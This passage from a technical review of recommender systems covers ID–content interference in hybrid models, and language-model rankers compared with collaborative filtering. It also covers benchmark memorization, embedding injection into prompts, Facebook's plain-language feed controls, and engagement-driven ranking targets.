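The new embeddings helped BM3 most, with gains of 9% on pet supplies and 18% on clothing. This is surprising because BM3 had performed about as well with noise as with image embeddings. BM3 may be able to use content when the embeddings are good enough, but the gains may also come from other properties of the new embeddings, such as their length or scale. The noise test covered only the older embeddings.

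Each of these embeddings comes with keywords that people can read. Pomo and colleagues added the keywords to an item-to-item recommender to check whether they were informative. With Phi-3.5-vision's keywords, the recommender's score rose from 6.79% to 6.98% for baby products, from 9.23% to 9.37% for pet supplies and from 4.00% to 4.07% for clothing. The keywords therefore contain some useful information about the products. This doesn't show that VBPR or BM3 used the same information, since an embedding contains much more than five keywords.

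### How ID and content learning interfere

Training both parts of a hybrid together can leave one of them poorly trained. In each of VBPR's training triples, the ID part and the content part of the score get corrections in proportion to the same error, where *z* is the score of the bought product *i* minus that of the other product, *j*:

error = 1 / (1 + exp(*z*)).

The interference can develop as follows:

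1. At the start, *z* is about 0, so the error is 0.5.
2. The content part learns quickly, because every purchase helps to train the matrix that all products share, while a product's ID embedding learns mainly from its own purchases. The older data on baby products has 160,792 interactions in total but only about 23 per product.
3. The content part begins to score *i* above *j*. If it contributes 2 to *z* and the ID part still contributes nothing, the error falls to 0.12.
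4. The ID part now gets corrections only about a quarter as strong as at the start, although it has learned almost nothing.

*Learning Item Representations Directly from Multimodal Features for Effective Recommendation* (Xin Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the second step. When the researchers trained VBPR and FREEDOM on baby products, the loss fell faster for the content part than for the ID part. They conclude that the ID embeddings are held back, but also suggest that the slow ID part keeps the model from making full use of the content.

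They also offer a proof that the content part gets larger corrections in the first pass through the data, but the measured losses are better evidence. The proof compares the matrix shared by all products with the ID embedding of a single product, and it adds up the corrections as if they all pointed in the same direction, though in practice some would cancel out. The researchers also trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales corrections, so larger corrections don't necessarily mean faster learning.

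The last two steps follow from an analysis by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Modality-Balanced Learning for Multimedia Recommendation*. They studied how text and images compete, and found that VBPR recommended clothing better with text alone than with both.

The ID part can also learn first. In *Enhancing ID and Text Fusion via Alternative Training in Session-based Recommendation* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues studied models that predict the next item in a shopping session. In the model they examined most closely, the ID part alone was almost as accurate as the whole model, while the text part was undertrained. Models trained only on IDs often matched or outperformed combined models.

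These findings are compatible because both parts learn from the same error, so whichever fits the data first weakens the corrections to the other. The proof by Xin Zhou and colleagues would suggest that content always has the early advantage, but the shopping sessions show that it doesn't always end up dominant. Researchers still describe the problem in much the same way, for example in *Tackling the Modality Inhibitance Effect with Wavelet-based Modality Integration in Multi-modal Recommendation* (2026), which distinguishes it from the harm done by redundant inputs.

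One remedy is to train the parts separately. Li and colleagues train them in turns, with each part learning from the other's predictions. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning with ID-Content Modality Alignment for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) reports that training the ID part first gave more stable results than training everything together.

Xin Zhou and colleagues built a model, LIRDRec, without item IDs. Its top 20 recommendations included 10.48% of the right baby products, compared with 10.02% for the best of ten other models. Removing text lowered its score by 17–26% across three Amazon categories, and removing images lowered it by 1–3%.

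LIRDRec's ablations didn't include a version with item IDs, so its success doesn't prove that IDs were the problem. Without a component that weights the different kinds of content, its score fell to 8.93%, below the 9.92% of FREEDOM, which does use IDs. LIRDRec also passes information between products and the users who bought them, so each product's representation still depends on who bought it.

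### Where the results disagree

The three sets of ablations agree better on BM3 than on VBPR. The table shows whether each model did better with real content:

| | Ye and colleagues: Amazon | Pomo and colleagues: newer Amazon data, images only | Hongyu Zhou and colleagues: baby products | Hongyu Zhou and colleagues: short videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | little or no gain | yes | yes (3.86% to 4.23%) | no (25.10% to 24.78%) |
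| BM3 | little or no gain | slightly, in one category | barely (5.61% to 5.64%) | no (20.82% to 20.26%) |
| FREEDOM | yes | yes | yes (4.43% to 6.27%) | no (22.26% to 21.62%) |

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement about VBPR. Hongyu Zhou and colleagues removed VBPR's content, which also makes the model smaller, instead of replacing it with noise. This doesn't explain the result of Pomo and colleagues, who used noise. Their data on baby products averages only three interactions per user, compared with eight in the older data, so content may have had more to add.

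FREEDOM's gain from content may be overstated. When noise replaces the content, FREEDOM links unrelated products and passes information between them, which could make it perform worse than a model without such links. In tests by Xin Zhou and colleagues, LightGCN, a simpler graph model that never uses content, scored 4.79% on baby products, while FREEDOM without content scored 4.43%. FREEDOM's gain is 31% when measured against LightGCN, instead of 42%.

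Content most clearly failed to help with the short videos. Ten of the 19 models did better without it, and a simple user-to-user filter beat all but one of the models. Hongyu Zhou and colleagues suggest that many of the images were unclear and that the text was vague or didn't match the images. The best model had its largest advantage over the simple filter among users with few interactions.

### What these datasets can't show about large platforms

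The Amazon categories in these tests have about 7,000 to 76,000 products each, while YouTube chooses from millions of videos. The researchers also filtered out products with few reviews and split the data at random, so the tests include few new products, for which content helps most.

The tests also used fixed encoders, whereas YouTube and Kuaishou train theirs on co-consumption. VBPR's stability with noise is weak evidence about models built on semantic IDs, such as TIGER, because they may have no separate item embeddings to use instead.

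Evidence from platforms suggests that content can matter a great deal. *FLUID* (2026) describes a system that ranks livestreams, whose IDs are short-lived. Adding content codes to the item IDs raised its AUC by 0.22%. Removing the IDs reduced this gain to 0.11%. Adding a second kind of content code then raised it to 0.23%, and restoring the IDs brought no further improvement.

Pinterest added a content embedding to its existing ranking models and compared them with the old versions in live tests. According to *PinCLIP* (2026), people saved about 15% more posts that were less than 28 days old in two parts of the site. The new models also had an additional input, so the tests don't fully separate the value of content from the value of a larger model. Pinterest could separate the two by shuffling the embeddings among posts, which would preserve their length and scale but break their connection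 to the pictures.

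## Language models that rank items and take written instructions

The hybrids in those tests received an item's content as a list of numbers. A language model can instead take item descriptions and a user's history as text and rank the candidates. It can use an item's subject and tone, and general knowledge, for example that people who bake bread may want to learn about sourdough starters. It can also act on a request like "less chess", which a pure collaborative filter can't do.

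### One ranking call

Suppose a language model ranks videos for user 3, who has watched the bread-baking video A and the hit music video D:

1. A cheaper retrieval system picks the candidates: the pasta video B, the chess lesson C and the new bread-baking video E.
2. A program writes a prompt with the titles of A and D, a numbered list of the candidates, and an instruction to rank them.
3. The model generates the candidates' numbers in order, for example E, B, C.
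4. The program matches the numbers to videos and shows them to user 3.

The model can put E first although nobody has watched it, provided that retrieval included it.

The last step can fail in ways that a dot product can't. *CascadeRec* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the software company Workday that recommends reports and planning documents to financial analysts. When the team tested Qwen3.5 on MovieLens films, the model wrote essays about its recommendations instead of a list in 97% of cases. The program kept the original order when it couldn't read an answer, so the accuracy scores looked normal, and the team found the problem only by counting the unreadable answers. The order of the candidates in the prompt can also affect the ranking, a problem that *Beyond Utility* (2024) calls severe.

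Another method asks the model a yes/no question about each candidate. The program compares the model's internal scores for the two answers:

P(click) = exp(*l*_yes) / (exp(*l*_yes) + exp(*l*_no)).

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1 for video E, the probability of "yes" is 0.73. If they score 0.5 and 1 for the chess lesson, it is 0.38. Scoring items this way avoids unreadable lists, but the model has to process a prompt for every candidate.

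Either method requires far more computation than a dot product, which takes about 100 arithmetic operations for two embeddings of 50 numbers. A language model with 8 billion parameters uses roughly 16 billion operations per token. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation* (Dong, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a model of that size scored 59 user–item pairs per second, compared with about 55,000 for the collaborative filter LightGCN. At those speeds, scoring 200 candidates would take 3.4 seconds with the language model and 4 milliseconds with LightGCN.

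Workday's system can do this because it handles only about 1,000 requests a day. It is also hard to train a conventional recommender for each customer company, because each has a small interaction log and a growing collection of documents.

### Comparisons with collaborative filtering

Dong and colleagues tested language models on five datasets. Each list of candidates contained the item that a person chose next, along with randomly sampled alternatives. The table shows how often the right item was in the top ten, weighted to reflect the normal mix of new and established items:

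| | Best collaborative or combined method | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and crafts products | 25.2% | 14.1% |
| Video games | 23.3% | 21.1% |
| News | 9.3% | 16.9% |
| Films | 60.2% | 19.0% |
| Restaurants | 27.4% | 8.9% |

The language model performed best only on news, where 91% of the articles people chose in the test had no clicks in the training data.

These tests guaranteed that the right item was on the list. In a live system, a retrieval step has to find it first. Dong and colleagues found that standard retrieval methods included it among 200 candidates only 5–23% of the time. The language model then often made the order worse. Among 1,000 restaurant customers, it moved the right restaurant out of the top ten for 37 and into it for 6. A small conventional ranking model improved the order of a similar set of candidates on all five datasets, so poor candidates don't fully explain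 the language model's results.

Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, found that scores on three Amazon datasets fell by 92–95% when the candidates were not guaranteed to include the correct item. This limit applies to any model that only reorders candidates, so the drop isn't a weakness of language models in particular. But none of the language models that Wang tested, the largest with 671 billion parameters, significantly outperformed collaborative filtering on these datasets.

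Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their language models improved on conventional recommenders by up to 5% in AUC and up to 170% in NDCG@10. However, the benchmark includes models trained further on interaction logs, and some of these models received item IDs or semantic IDs instead of text, so the gains don't show that descriptions predict better than behaviour. Liu, Wang and colleagues also judged the language models too slow for real-time use. Conventional recommenders that used language-model embeddings achieved up to 95% of the language models' accuracy and were much faster.

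### New and experienced users

We might expect general knowledge to help most with new users. Zhao and colleagues tested this by hiding all but the last few purchases of Amazon electronics customers. The models ranked the next product against 19 others, and the table shows their NDCG@10:

| Visible purchases | Collaborative filter | Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.507 | 0.356 | 0.410 |
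| 5 | 0.542 | 0.479 | 0.525 |
| 20 | 0.545 | 0.513 | 0.551 |

The language models did worst with the shortest histories. One purchase gives a language model very little information, while a collaborative filter can combine that purchase with patterns from all other customers. More computation didn't help Mistral. For customers with one visible purchase, combining three of its answers per customer lowered its score from 0.356 to 0.337.

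*Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the opposite. Language models generally did better than other neural networks for users with up to five interactions, and worse for users with more. One possible reason for the conflict is that this study measured errors in predicted ratings, not the order of a list. Another is that Zhao and colleagues trained their collaborative filter on data that included the hidden purchases, which made it perform better than it would for customers who are actually new.

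Zhao and colleagues found a significant gain only for MovieLens users with 20 visible films, where Mistral raised the score from 0.038 to 0.048. They interpret this gain cautiously because the collaborative filter did unusually badly with this group.

### Popularity bias

The results on popularity bias depend on the task. When Dong and colleagues replaced the random alternatives in the video game data with mostly popular games, the best collaborative method's success rate fell from 15.7% to 8.4%, because such methods ranked popular games above the right one. The success rate of a language model with 8 billion parameters rose from 14.3% to 17.1%.

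But a language model that generates recommendations without a list of candidates may favour whatever was common in its training text. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) examines how different prompts lead to the same popular articles. A language model may therefore have less popularity bias than a collaborative filter when it chooses from a list, but still have a lot when it recommends without one.

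### Memorized test sets

Researchers often test recommenders on public datasets, which may also be in the language models' training text. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) checked this for MovieLens-1M, a dataset of a million film ratings from 6,040 users. They gave each model a film's ID number from the dataset and asked for the title. The numbers are arbitrary, so general knowledge of films doesn't help.

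GPT-4o produced the right title for 81% of the films. It also reproduced the exact gender, age, occupation and postcode entries for 17% of the users, and it reproduced 9% of the interactions. Some of these interactions may have been lucky guesses, since many people watch the same popular films. The model recalled 89% of the most popular fifth of the films and 64% of the least popular fifth.

When GPT-4o recommended films from this dataset, its first suggestion was right for 28% of users, compared with 4% for matrix factorization. Di Palma and colleagues show that this test is unreliable, because the models had memorized part of the dataset. Within each family, models that had memorized more usually recommended better, but there were exceptions. Llama-3.3 70B reproduced only 2% of the interactions, the lowest share of the nine models, and its first suggestion was still right for 23% of users.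 The results therefore don't show how much memorization raised each score.

In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence that exposing a language model to test data can inflate a recommender's scores. They trained a language model on a tenth of MovieLens-1M, including some of the test data, and built a recommender on it. The AUC rose by 29% to 0.96 for interactions the model had seen, but by only 2.6% to 0.76 for those it hadn't. Most of the improvement thus came from recalling specific interactions, not from learning more about people's tastes. Contamination with data from unrelated datasets, however, often made the recommender worse.

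General knowledge about films is a legitimate advantage because a live recommender could use it too, but memorized ratings are not, since a platform's current users don't have published histories for the model to recall.

### Giving the model behavioural data

Item descriptions don't reveal which items share an audience, so researchers have looked for ways to give language models behavioural data as well.

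One way is to insert embeddings into the prompt. *GraphLoRA* (2026) starts with user and item embeddings from matrix factorization. A small network converts each one to the length that the language model uses for words, and the result replaces a placeholder in the prompt. The model then processes the pasta video's audience data like another word beside the title. A system called BinLLM instead converts the embeddings into strings of binary digits and includes those in the prompt as text.

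Zhang and colleagues compared these methods before contaminating the model. On books, a language model trained on text alone had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.80 for one with matrix factorization embeddings and 0.82 for BinLLM. The gains on MovieLens were smaller, with AUCs of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74. Behavioural data can also make a model less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?*, text-only models did poorly with phrasings they hadn't trained on, while the model with embeddings remained accurate.

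These gains could come from the extra parameters, as with some of the hybrids that did equally well when given noise. *REPREC* (2026) tested for this by giving the model another user's embedding. Accuracy fell, although the embedding's form and the number of parameters were unchanged, so the model was using information about the particular user.

Even so, language models don't necessarily make good use of behavioural data. *Token-level Collaborative Alignment for LLM-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) trained the sequence model SASRec on increasing amounts of data and fed its embeddings into a language model with a method called CoLLM. The table shows how often the right item was in the top five:

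| Training data for SASRec | SASRec alone | Language model with SASRec's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.30% | 2.46% |
| Medium | 2.74% | 2.09% |
| Large | 3.16% | 2.12% |

The language model helped when SASRec had little data, but SASRec did better alone when it had more. The researchers trained the language model on the same 10,000 examples each time, which may have limited how much it could learn from better embeddings.

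Wang tried the simplest approach, putting the collaborative filter's ranks and scores into the prompt. The language model's results came closer to the filter's, but mainly because the model changed the filter's order less.

### Facebook's "Your Algorithm"

A written request can express something that behaviour doesn't show, such as a wish to stop watching videos that one keeps clicking on. But *ReRec* (2026) found that when several items met a person's written request equally well, language models chose better among them if they were also given the person's history.

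In October 2026 Facebook introduced written requests for its main feed and its short videos, called Reels. Its owner, Meta, had first offered the feature, Your Algorithm, on Instagram Reels in December 2025, according to Sizov's *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, describes what people can do with it:

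- see topics that the system has inferred they are interested in, and add or remove some
- type what they want to see more or less of in their own words
- answer follow-up questions after marking a post "Interested" or "Not interested"

Facebook told users that their recommendations would "update in real time". A list of topics is easier to understand and correct than an embedding, but it may not include everything that affects the ranking. If someone removed "chess" from the list, the record of chess videos they had watched could still influence other predictions.

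*Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), Postoria's guide for marketers, says that Meta uses language models to interpret the typed feedback alongside existing signals, such as what people watch and engage with. It notes that Meta's announcement gives no formula for how much weight typed preferences get. Meta was slightly more specific about two earlier buttons for Reels. According to a statement quoted by Social Media Today, "Show More" temporarily raised the ranking score of a video and others like it, and "Show Less" temporarily lowered the video's score.

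The weight matters because a system can interpret a request correctly and still hardly follow it. Suppose user 4, a chess fan, types "less chess". The system predicts a 60% chance that user 4 will watch a new chess video and a 30% chance for a pasta video. If the request lowers the chess video's score by 20%, the score falls to 0.48 and the chess video still ranks first. The pasta video ranks first only if the request cuts the chess video's score by more than half.

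Outsiders could measure the effect of a request without knowing the formula. They could create pairs of accounts with the same viewing history, type a request into one of each pair, and compare how many posts on the topic each receives. Checking again after several weeks would show whether the effect lasts, especially if the user still clicks on chess videos occasionally.

### Understanding an item and serving the user

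Understanding content affects only how accurately a recommender predicts its target, and the company chooses that target, so a recommender that understands content isn't necessarily better for its users. The yes/no method above ranks items by the probability of a click. A model that recognizes a misleading headline could rank it lower because it misleads people, or higher because people click on it. Training on clicks favours ranking it higher if the headline attracts clicks.

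LinkedIn's Llama-based retrieval system processes the text of every post but learned from engagement which posts to retrieve. In *Facebook Feed AI system*, Meta says that its models help select content "you're most likely to engage with", and also that it wants people to see content they enjoy and find interesting. These two goals often agree, but they can conflict when someone keeps watching videos and later regrets it.

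The comparisons with collaborative filtering can't show whether content makes recommendations better for users, because they mostly count a recommendation as correct if it matches what the person clicked on, bought or watched next. A language model could score higher on these measures without making users more satisfied, or score lower while following their requests more closely. For example, if a user asks for less chess and then clicks on a chess video, the usual test counts that video as the right answer.

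Companies can choose other targets. Meta said in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that it combined predictions based on behaviour with predictions based on user surveys. Users can say in a survey whether a post was worth their time, which a click doesn't show. A model that processes the post could learn from these answers which kinds of content people value afterwards and apply this to new posts. How much users benefit would still depend on how much weight the company gives these predictions when they conflict with predicted engagement.
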